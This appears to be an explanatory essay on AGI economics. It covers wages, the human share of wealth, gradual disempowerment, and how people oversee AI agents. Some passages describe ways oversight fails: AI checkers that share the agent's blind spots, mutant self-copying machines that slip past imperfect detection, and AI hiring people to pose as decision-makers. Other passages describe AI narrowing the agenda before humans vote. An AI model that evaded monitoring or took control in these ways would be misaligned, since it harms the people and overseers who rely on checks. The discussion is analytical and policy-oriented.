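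Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that people know how to do all economically valuable work with computers and the machines they control. That takes computing capacity, or "compute", which is scarce at first but keeps growing. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, concludes that a worker will eventually earn the value of the compute that the worker saves. With one kind of worker, and if the economy needs every kind of work in order to keep growing, output is

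*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *kL*),

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *L* the number of workers, *k* the compute needed to replace one worker, and *A* the output from one unit of compute. Each worker earns *Ak*.

Suppose there are 100 workers, it takes 10 units of compute to replace one, and each unit produces $5,000 a year, so a worker earns $50,000. With 1,000 units of compute, output is $10 million and wages are half of it. With 99,000 units, output is $500 million, but wages still total $5 million, so the labour share falls to 1%. Restrepo expects it to approach zero. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, compared with an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. One estimate of the long-run limit on computing capacity is 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

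Restrepo argues that workers cannot avoid competing with machines in "bottleneck" work by specialising in whatever machines do relatively badly, as trade theory might suggest. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. A fixed number of people cannot keep up, so machines end up doing some of this work too, and the cost of compute then determines what it pays. Other work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, may stay entirely human because growth doesn't depend on it, but it pays less than the cost of automating it, since firms would otherwise automate it.

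Wages need not fall even if the labour share approaches zero. Restrepo shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If the wider economy employs them instead, they must be worth at least that much to it. This protects workers as a group, but a single profession's pay can still drop suddenly when computers learn the last task that only its members could do.

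The argument also fails if production needs something else in limited supply, such as land, because the AI-free zone would have to outbid the rest of the economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and land income together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". People's security would then depend on what they own and no longer on their work.

### Automation against investment

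*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition by ranking tasks by how much computation each requires, with machines taking over those that need the least first. The tasks complement one another, so automating some of them is of limited use while others remain scarce. For example, cheap accounting does little for a builder if no plumber is available.

Automation raises output, which pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment helps workers because more machines make human labour relatively scarce. If automation outpaces investment, wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work, and this can happen while there are still tasks that only people do.

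| Simulation | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
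| A burst, then a slow tail | Many tasks at once, then few | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages therefore depend heavily on whether enough tasks stay hard to automate. If the supply of harder tasks is endless, Korinek and Suh's formula, with the values from their simulations, gives long-run wage growth of twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, as long as that rate is no more than 9% a year. Wage growth slows above 9%, and wages collapse above 18%. These thresholds are only illustrative, since capital in the fully automated version of this economy earns 50% a year before depreciation.

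A scarce natural resource removes much of this protection. Korinek and Suh rerun their business-as-usual scenario with a fixed supply of minerals or energy, whose owners receive a tenth of all income. In this version, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, human labour is no longer scarcer than machines, even though people still have tasks that machines cannot do.

Society might also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that a preference for work done by people would hold back growth. World output has grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 since the Industrial Revolution, much of it through automation, and anyone who had expected this preference to hold back growth in the past would have forecast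 badly.

The labour share could even rise if people got tired of machine-made goods. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which each extra unit of these goods adds much less satisfaction than the last. With human labour fixed at one unit, increasing machine-made goods from 1 unit to 10 raises labour's share of spending from 9% to 99%, because another unit of the goods becomes almost worthless. This result holds only if nobody invents new goods that people still want. Forethought expects the labour share to approach zero eventually, and notes that even a substantial share might go to a few top entertainers.

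### Young workers' jobs in 2026

The evidence so far shows fewer openings for some young people but no general loss of work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. About half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them.

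Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about what caused the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked one such survey for the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high for the season, even counting people who wanted a job but had not been actively searching. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who would once have become a programmer may have found a job in a less exposed occupation. Employment in programming would then fall without raising unemployment.

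Results from France and Canada are similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment had not changed differently at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that employment in Canada grew at every level of exposure up to December 2025, though more slowly for younger workers.

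None of this favours one of Korinek and Suh's simulations over another, because wages in the 20-year AGI simulation also rise before they collapse. The division of income between workers and capital may be an earlier sign than wages. Fortune (2026) reported in September that workers' share of US income was the lowest on record, but many things besides AI affect that figure. Anthropic also expects capital's share to rise in its scenarios for 2030. In its modest scenario, GDP is only 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, a much smaller change than in the AGI models.

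### Machines that make more machines

Machines in those models produce whatever their owners want. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, instead consider machines whose software favours making more machines. This is the model Hadfield and Koh summarise, in which human consumption falls to zero.

In one model, machines run on electricity, which is in fixed supply, and produce either consumer goods or new machines. Each machine's software sets the split between the two, and every new machine gets a copy of its parent's software. An efficient machine makes one replacement and otherwise produces consumer goods. Occasionally, a copying error produces a mutant that makes slightly more than one replacement.

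Suppose *H* machines together produce 10√*H* units a year and wear out after a year.

| | Machines | Output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for people | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Outcome after mutants take over | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A 26th machine would add slightly less than one unit of output, which is not quite enough to replace it, so people are best off with 25. After the mutants take over, output is twice as high and all of it goes into machines. GDP would double if statisticians counted the new machines as investment, but net domestic product, which subtracts wear and tear, would fall from 25 to zero.

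Whether this happens depends on how well buyers understand the software. If they can read it perfectly, a mutant's price can fall so low that firms have no reason to give it the electricity it needs to multiply. If they cannot read it at all, mutants get as much electricity as any other machine and gradually outnumber the rest. Ely and Szentes' main result is that when buyers have partial information, however accurate, the only stable outcome is the one with no human consumption.

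A very small mutation is too hard to detect. Suppose buyers estimate how many copies each machine makes and scrap all the copies of any machine whose estimate exceeds 1.1. Suppose also that their estimates are off by at most 0.1, and that errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. Buyers then catch a mutant that makes 1.01 copies only once in 200 times. It leaves an average of about 1.005 surviving copies in each generation, while an efficient machine leaves exactly one, so the mutants double in number about every 140 generations.

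### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Ely and Szentes prove what happens eventually, but not how long it takes. If buyers' estimates were ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading mutant would need about 14,000 generations to double. That is about 14,000 years for robots that build a successor once a year, but about ten days for software that copies itself every minute. Better monitoring may therefore be enough for factories but not for software.

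The proof also requires large errors to be rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 mutant 5% of the time. The mutant would then leave an average of 0.96 copies per generation and die out. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly, with no sudden drop at the maximum error. This assumption is reasonable for most measurements, but it means the result depends on how errors are distributed as well as on their size.

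The model favours people by assuming that they own the firms and the electricity throughout, and that they decide how much electricity each machine gets. It also puts them at a disadvantage, because nobody in it can rewrite the software, whereas a real company could restore last year's version from a backup. Owners in the model also can't agree among themselves to switch off machines that produce nothing for anyone.

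*The Selfish Machine* objects more broadly to evolutionary arguments of this kind, because people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and can select for obedience even in a ruthless market. The paper accepts that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. But breeders select for traits they can see, and Ely and Szentes' mutants succeed because buyers can't see the difference. The two arguments therefore differ mainly over how much people will be able to observe.

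### An economy without human customers

Production need not collapse if people have no wages to spend, because firms also buy from one another. A company that builds data centres for other companies does not need households to buy anything. A popular version of the worry that production would collapse is Van Geelen's essay about "Ghost GDP", output that appears in national accounts but never circulates through the real economy, which Fortune (2026) quoted in February. Falling wages could well cause a slump. But if firms generally try to grow as fast as they can, as *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) assumes, a lack of shoppers would change what they produce more than how much.

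*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an economy in which the resources that agents take for their own purposes compete with human consumption and useful investment. If agents' use of resources grows faster than productivity, people can end up in a "Hollow Economy", which could look prosperous because it is full of digital activity but is short of things people can use. In a second, stable case, agents produce enough to cover their own costs and pay for a large rise in human consumption.

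The paper attributes the apparent boom partly to the number of transactions between agents. That part is doubtful because payments between firms cancel out in GDP, as they did when three agents produced one $10 report. Spending on new machines and software does count, so GDP could still rise while people consumed less. Household consumption would be a better warning sign than GDP.

### How fast the human share could fall

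People's share of the economy could also shrink even if no machines are faulty. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AI systems that hold their own capital instead of earning profits for human owners. As long as these systems respect human property, people and machines both build up wealth. Growth speeds up, but people's share falls towards zero because the machines' part of the economy grows faster.

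Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this could happen. Call the part of total wealth that people hold for their own use the human share. If people earn a return *r* on their wealth and each year spend a fraction *c* of it on top of their wages, their wealth grows at *r* − *c*. If total wealth grows at *g*, the human share changes at a rate of

*r* − *c* − *g*.

When *r* equals *g* and *c* is 3%, the share falls by 3% a year and halves in about 23 years, since ln 2/0.03 ≈ 23. Human wealth still grows if *g* is more than 3%.

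| Return and growth rate | Human wealth after 23 years | Total wealth after 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 times as large | 1.6 times as large |
| 5% | 1.6 times as large | 3.2 times as large |
| 10% | 5 times as large | 10 times as large |

In all three rows the human share has halved, but people are poorer only in the first.

The human share of wealth halves every 23 years only once it is already small. While people own most of the total, their spending slows its growth, so *g* is lower than *r*. If machine-run firms earn the same return and reinvest everything, the ratio of human to machine wealth halves every 23 years. Starting from a human share of 90%, the ratio falls from 9 to 4.5 in the first 23 years, leaving people with 82%. They would still own half after about 73 years. The decline is slow at first, and it is easier to correct early on.

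### Who owns the machine-run firms

The main objection to this arithmetic is that firms have shareholders. If people own a company, the profits it reinvests belong to them, so the human share does not fall no matter how little the company pays out. In Restrepo's model, income from compute likewise goes to whoever owns the compute. A machine-run firm's wealth falls outside the human share only if no person has a claim on it or the claim never yields anything.

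Firms that own one another could produce the second situation. Suppose two companies each hold 90% of the other's shares, and people hold the remaining 10% of both. Formally, people still have a claim to everything the two companies own, because they are the only shareholders other than the companies themselves. But with 10% of the votes, they cannot make either company pay a dividend. If both companies reinvest all their profits, people can gain only by selling their shares. If the companies buy all of those shares, no person owns any part of either company.

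This reply identifies a possibility but does not show that it is likely. Shareholders would have to accept companies that never paid them, or sell their shares without investing in anything else. An agent with its own wallet and no living owner, like the one Hu and Fangting imagine, would lead to the same outcome more directly, but such agents would have to become very rich before they affected the human share. A more immediate concern is that owners could keep their shares but lose the ability to direct the companies.

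### Land and energy

A falling human share of wealth need not hurt people who mainly buy things that machines can make more of. If total wealth grows at 5% a year and people spend 3% of theirs each year, human wealth rises by about 60% in 23 years, and so does the number of phones, medicines or translations that people can buy at today's prices.

Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. If its price rises in line with total wealth, it more than triples over the same 23 years. Human wealth then buys only half as much land as before, though it buys more manufactured goods such as phones. If machine-run firms wanted farmland for data centres or solar panels, food could also become more expensive. In Ely and Szentes' model, the scarce resource is electricity, and machines eventually use the entire supply.

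Two things could prevent this harm. AI may expand the supply, for example by finding cheaper ways to generate power, which is one reason Restrepo expects little damage to workers as a group. People who own land also gain when its price rises, so homeowners are protected. But people who rent and have no other assets face higher rents while the cost of compute holds down their wages. The overall human share doesn't show how many people are in this position.

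### Three long-run outcomes and the policies that affect them

| Outcome | What brings it about | Human share of wealth | Human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | People own the firms, or regularly receive new wealth from them | Stable | Grows with the economy |
| Relative decline | Machine-run firms reinvest more than people do | Falls towards zero | Can grow for a long time, except for land and other scarce goods |
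| Crowding out | Machines take resources that people need | Falls towards zero, or is worth nothing | Falls, to zero in Ely and Szentes' model |

Relative decline can turn into crowding out if machine-run firms begin to compete with people for necessities, so even a society that is content with relative decline has to protect its supply of food, housing and energy.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas proposes a sovereign wealth fund that gives everyone a stake in capital, and cites existing funds in Alaska and the United Arab Emirates. Imas argues that this would support demand and, unlike a tax on AI companies, would not discourage investment. But if the government buys the fund's shares with tax revenue, the tax may discourage investment, and if it waits until shares are expensive, the same money buys fewer.

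A single gift of shares would only postpone the decline. If it brought the human share back to 90%, and people went on spending 3% of their wealth a year, their share would again fall to half in about 73 years. A regular transfer would stabilise the share. If people received 1% of machine-held wealth every year, their share would settle at one third. At that point machines hold twice as much as people, so the transfer adds 2% a year to human wealth, and human and machine wealth both grow one percentage point more slowly than the return. In general, the human share settles at the transfer rate divided by people's spending rate, so a 2% transfer would stabilise it at two thirds.

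Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. A universal income lets people benefit from what machines produce without owning the machines, so they depend on future governments to keep paying it. Treating compute as a public resource also gives the public ownership, but only of the data centres the policy covers. If the state owned today's data centres and private firms built all the new ones, the state's share would soon be small.

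Korinek and Suh also consider slowing automation. This can raise wages considerably, but society gives up a growing fraction of its potential output. Slowing automation might make sense to give people time to acquire assets, but by itself it does nothing for those who have neither a job nor property.

### If agents' consumption counts as welfare

All these verdicts are based only on what people consume. *Explosive growth from AI automation* points out that if AI systems could own property and choose what to consume, prices and world output would reflect their preferences as well as ours. Someone who also counted the AI systems' welfare might see people's relative decline as a transfer to new members of society instead of a loss.

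The machines in Ely and Szentes' model have no preferences or experiences, only a number that determines how many copies they make. Even if machines' welfare matters, anyone who calls an economy of 100 such machines better than one of 25 machines with human consumers would have to show that the machines can be well off and that making copies makes them so.

If the machines did benefit, their gain might exceed people's loss, and an observer who simply added up welfare could prefer the outcome, even though people would be just as deprived. By the standard of the first welfare theorem, neither the move from 25 units of human consumption to zero nor its later reversal would be an improvement, because people would lose from the first and machines from the second.

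Recognising AI agents as consumers could raise GDP even if nothing else changed. When a company buys $1,000 of electricity to run an agent, national accounts treat the purchase as a business cost. If the law recognised the agent as a consumer and the company paid it $1,000 to buy the same electricity, the purchase would count as consumption and GDP would be $1,000 higher. The agent and everyone else would have the same amount of electricity as before.

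## Whether people can keep control of resources they own

In most of these growth models, people do well if they own the machines or the firms that run them. But ownership helps only if owners can still decide what happens to their property and collect what it earns. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose that ability through a series of small improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power.

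The economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument has four steps. Economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and spending. AI removes that dependence. Owners and firms that keep people in charge of decisions then lose out to competitors. As people lose influence in markets, they also lose influence over the state that protects their property. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees, points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that none of this requires an agent to disobey or misunderstand its instructions.

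People can delegate decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a sensible standard, under which people keep meaningful agency if their institutions let them shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, even if they don't supervise every action. By this standard, the trustees of a pension fund whose agent makes every trade have kept control if they can replace the agent or manage without it.

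### Economies serve people partly because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people exert on an economy deliberately, for example by refusing to buy a product, from the influence they have because firms depend on their labour and thinking. Even if its owners care little about the town, a mine in a remote town has to pay enough to attract miners, and a strike stops production. If machines dig the ore, the owners can ignore the town even though their attitude towards it hasn't changed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people find this dependence hard to appreciate because nobody has seen an economy without it.

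How well people are treated doesn't always match how useful they are to the economy. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work, while plantation owners brutally treated the enslaved people whose work they depended on. Law, family ties and political rights may affect how people are treated more than an economy's need for workers does.

Kulveit and colleagues can accept most of this, since they claim only that the need for workers is one of several things that protect people. The history of slavery suggests that being needed helps workers mainly when they are free to stop working. Pensioners live largely on taxes, profits and family help, which come from an economy full of workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether these protections would survive in an economy that needed almost nobody's work.

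### AI removes that need

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost every economic role, including decision-making. People whose wages fall have less to spend, so firms have less reason to produce what those people want.

The theory of gains from trade gives some grounds for optimism. Suppose an hour of machine time produces 100 reports or 20 shirts, and an hour of a person's time produces 1 report or 2 shirts. The machine is better at both, but its owner gives up 5 reports for each shirt it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. If they trade at 2 reports per shirt, the person can spend an hour making 2 shirts and trade them for 4 reports instead of producing 1, and the machine's owner gets each shirt for 2 reports instead of 5.

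The person gains from the trade but may not earn enough to live on. If a report sells for $1, the person earns $32 in an eight-hour day. If machine-run firms have bid up the price of land and energy so far that a day's food and shelter costs $40, the person cannot survive on that wage. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, that most people may not produce enough to justify the physical resources that sustain them.

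People who own property can also get income from it. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed in his response to *Gradual Disempowerment* that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Shareholders can vote out directors, and they can benefit from a company without understanding it, because they can demand a dividend and see whether it is paid.

Ownership works well for people who hold shares, but it protects their benefit from resources better than their control over how those resources are used. Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital may not be enough. One possible reason is that owners who rely on agents for every forecast have little basis for overruling them. If a pension fund's agent advises that paying out more now would cut members' future pensions by a third, the trustees can still insist on the higher payout.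 But without an independent forecast, they cannot tell whether they are correcting the agent or harming the members.

Mowshowitz replies to Cowen that many people will deliberately set up agents that answer to no owner, because such agents work more efficiently. Whether those agents could own anything would depend on the law.

### Competition punishes those who keep people deciding

Suppose two wholesalers would each earn a 3% margin, but one spends 2% of sales on having a manager approve every order. It remains profitable but has only a third as much to invest as its rival, so it gradually loses market share. This puts pressure on it to remove the manager, even if nobody orders it to. *human empowerment in an ai society* similarly treats the loss of power as a problem of system design more than of individual greed.

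An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" describes the same pressure, observing that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*).

But the manager may be worth the cost. If approval prevents losses equal to 2.5% of sales, the wholesaler that keeps its manager will grow faster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, predicts that the ability to certify agents' work will become a company's most defensible advantage. Competition therefore removes only the human checks that cost a firm more than they save it, though some of those checks may protect other people.

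Owners might also keep control without slowing down by using agents that are completely loyal to them. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. But a loyal agent will still advise its owner to do what competition requires. If ten shopkeepers would all prefer a market in which people set prices, but each gains by automating first, each shopkeeper's loyal agent may recommend automating.

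The agents could instead help the shopkeepers negotiate an agreement to keep people involved, since they make bargaining take less effort. The agreement would not bind shops that hadn't joined it, though, and competition authorities might mistake it for a cartel, so it would probably need legal backing.

### Influence lost in markets weakens influence over the state

Governments depend on citizens for taxes and labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or another natural resource and has less reason to answer to its citizens. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits on automation, which lets them automate further.

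Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, which is a counterexample to the view that democracy depends on governments needing their citizens' taxes. A vote also counts the same whether or not the voter pays income tax. Mowshowitz doubts that taxation is crucial and puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or stop working.

Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil, and its government and economy still depend on its citizens' work. Its example gives some hope that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from, but it is little guide to a state that could do without its citizens' labour. If strong institutions make the difference, governments have the best chance of protecting people's influence while they still need workers.

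Regulation could help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue, human oversight of key decisions, and limits on AI systems owning assets and participating in markets. Mowshowitz replies that such rules would be expensive and difficult to enforce across countries, and that AI systems could hire people to pose as the decision-makers.

Foreign competition may be a less serious problem than Mowshowitz suggests, because a country can apply its rules to everything sold there, as many do with food safety. But rules requiring human review would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can test food but can't tell from a signature whether the person who signed a decision understood it. Mowshowitz asks what oversight is worth if the reviewers know that they cannot judge the decisions and that their employer will probably replace them if they slow things down.

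### Why people cannot check everything

Catalini and colleagues explain this problem by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore grows.

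They believe this explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which take only seconds to check. The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices to orders | Runaway risk zone: choosing suppliers for thousands of small orders |
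| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: fitting a suit | Pure tacit zone: judging which young scientist will do great work |

The runaway risk zone matters most for control because firms have a reason to automate work in this zone even though nobody can tell whether the agents are doing it well.

### A thousand decisions a day and time to check 50

Suppose a purchasing agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are bad. An employee checking these decisions always recognises a bad one but needs eight minutes per decision, so 50 checks take 6 hours and 40 minutes, a full working day.

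If the employee picks the 50 at random, they find one bad decision every two days on average, and on about 60% of days they find none. Random checks are still a good way to measure the agent's performance. After 20 working days, the employee has checked 1,000 decisions and found about 10 bad ones, which puts the error rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. But about 190 other bad decisions have gone through unchecked. If the agent makes one disastrous decision a year, there is only a 5% chance that the employee will see it.

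The employee could check the 50 largest orders instead. If those account for 80% of spending, a person would still review most of the money spent. But a dishonest seller who learns this could split a $100,000 order into 20 orders of $5,000 to avoid attention. The employee could also miss small orders that matter a great deal, such as one for a $50 part that a whole machine depends on.

Checking every decision would take 20 employees. If each employee costs $400 a day, checking costs $8 per decision. Suppose a bad decision costs the firm $200. Since one in 100 is bad, the average loss is $2 per decision, so the firm saves money by leaving most decisions unchecked.

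Now suppose each bad decision also costs people outside the firm $1,000. The average loss to everyone is $12 per decision, so an $8 check would be worthwhile for society but still not for the firm. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which firms keep the gains from unverified agents and others share the risk. They recommend liability rules that make firms bear that risk. If this firm had to compensate outsiders in full, it would choose to check.

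Liability would not increase the number of people able to check an agent's decisions, and the number of decisions may keep rising. If an agent making 1,000 decisions a day doubled that number every year, it would make 32,000 a day after five years, and 50 checks a day would cover about 0.16% of them.

The number of people who can check AI agents' work well could even shrink. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate the routine work that once taught beginners their profession. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior staff record their knowledge as training data for the systems that replace them. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the first prediction but may have other causes. In a related model by MIT researchers, very accurate agents discourage people from learning for themselves. This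 erodes the general knowledge that everyone relies on, and the erosion has a tipping point.

### Whether AI can do the checking

Another AI system might be able to judge whether a purchase was wise, which a spending limit cannot do. Suppose an AI checker reviews all 1,000 decisions and flags 50 of them, including 9 of the 10 bad ones. The employee reviews those 50 and stops 9 bad decisions a day instead of one every two days. An improvement this large greatly weakens the claim that human time limits how many decisions people can control.

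The improvement depends on the checker and the purchasing agent making different mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers can create false confidence because AI systems share blind spots. If the checker runs on the same model as the agent and overlooks 8 of the 10 bad decisions, the employee stops only 2. The firm's records would still show that a person had reviewed every flagged decision.

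Adding a second checker may not help. Two checkers that each miss 10% of bad decisions together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if their mistakes are identical.

The employee could look for bad decisions that the AI misses by spending 10 of the 50 daily checks on decisions it did not flag. If 8 of those 950 decisions are bad, the employee will find one about every 12 days. If only one is bad, it will take about 95 days. A firm can find out this way that its checker is poor, but by then dozens of bad decisions may have gone through. It can do better with checkers built on different models, if those models do not share weaknesses.

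Mowshowitz discusses a more ambitious plan from the researcher Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI monitoring to keep people in control and help well-behaved AI systems stay ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz notes that the plan would require a cap on the pace of AI progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

Even a perfect AI checker can only compare decisions with the goals people have given it. People still have to notice when a goal is wrong, which is easier if they see some of the decisions themselves.

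### RAND's model of human agency

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), who work at the research organisation RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to offer a way to measure the loss of control. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

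For example, suppose the pension fund's investment committee has five members and decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are always ten such coalitions. The table shows how their composition changes as agents replace people on the committee.

| Committee | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
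| 3 people, 2 agents | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 agents | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two agents on the committee, every decision still needs at least one person's vote. If a third agent replaces a person, the agents can decide without people, and people can no longer decide without an agent.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which people can lose agency. An organisation can remove people from decisions or give AI systems a vote, and this committee has done both. The third way is for AI to control the agenda. If all five members are people but an agent reduces 100 possible investments to 3 before they meet, counting the voters will not reveal the loss of agency. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism because people never learn about the options that AI excluded.

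The formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A human dictator or a committee that requires unanimity would also fit that description, so analysts have to consider the coalition's size and membership too. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state if AI systems were in charge. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complex and expensive.

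Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas, such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The level would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. One possible rule is that every decisive coalition must include a person. The committee with two agents would meet this rule, but the one with three would not. A stricter rule might require that people can outvote the agents even when one person sides with the agents. Even the committee with two agents would fail that rule, because its three human members have a majority only if they all agree.

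These thresholds measure whether people take part in decisions, but not whether they can judge what they approve. If one employee had to approve all 1,000 of the purchasing agent's decisions in a day, they would have 24 seconds for each. A person would be involved in every decision, but few decisions would get a real review. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have, and how broad the AI's authority is. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

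Moon and Boudreaux's most practical recommendation is for organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The pension fund could test this by having its staff run the portfolio without the agent for a week, which would reveal missing skills more reliably than counting votes.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand major decisions to AI at all. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quoted someone who builds AI at a large lab and expects AI to rule people permanently. He did not want this, but saw no alternative and thought it better than everyone dying. A week later, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a version of a lecture on the same attitude in which he gave his own views. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent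 Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball rejects the idea and uses "consensus" to mean a shared belief that the outcome is inevitable, not that it is good.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this claim, but also quoted public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had supported turning over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans".

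Mills contrasted these remarks with statements by rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also reported Amodei's view that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

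Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He described handing governance to AI as "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He was open to slowing or stopping some deployments to give people time to adapt to job losses, and to limiting how autonomously AI builds its successors. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

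The dispute continued after Amodei's reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic. But Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei had cited essays and interviews in which he called for democratic oversight, and that Axios stood by its story. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disagreed and cited more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

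The companies' public positions are closer than the argument suggests. Altman has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. All of these executives sell systems that take over more work each year, and they have commercial reasons to present themselves as defenders of human control.

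Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks works for a single decision but does not fully answer Kulveit and colleagues. Choosing investments for one pension fund is a task, but if agents did it for nearly every fund, they would largely determine which industries grew, without anyone having voted to let them govern. Amodei also sees a danger in automation, since he is willing to slow some deployments, but the limits he names do not cover this case. The economy in his 2024 essay would go further, since AI systems would direct resources while people received the benefit. He presented it as one possibility and suggested that the distribution could be based on human values.

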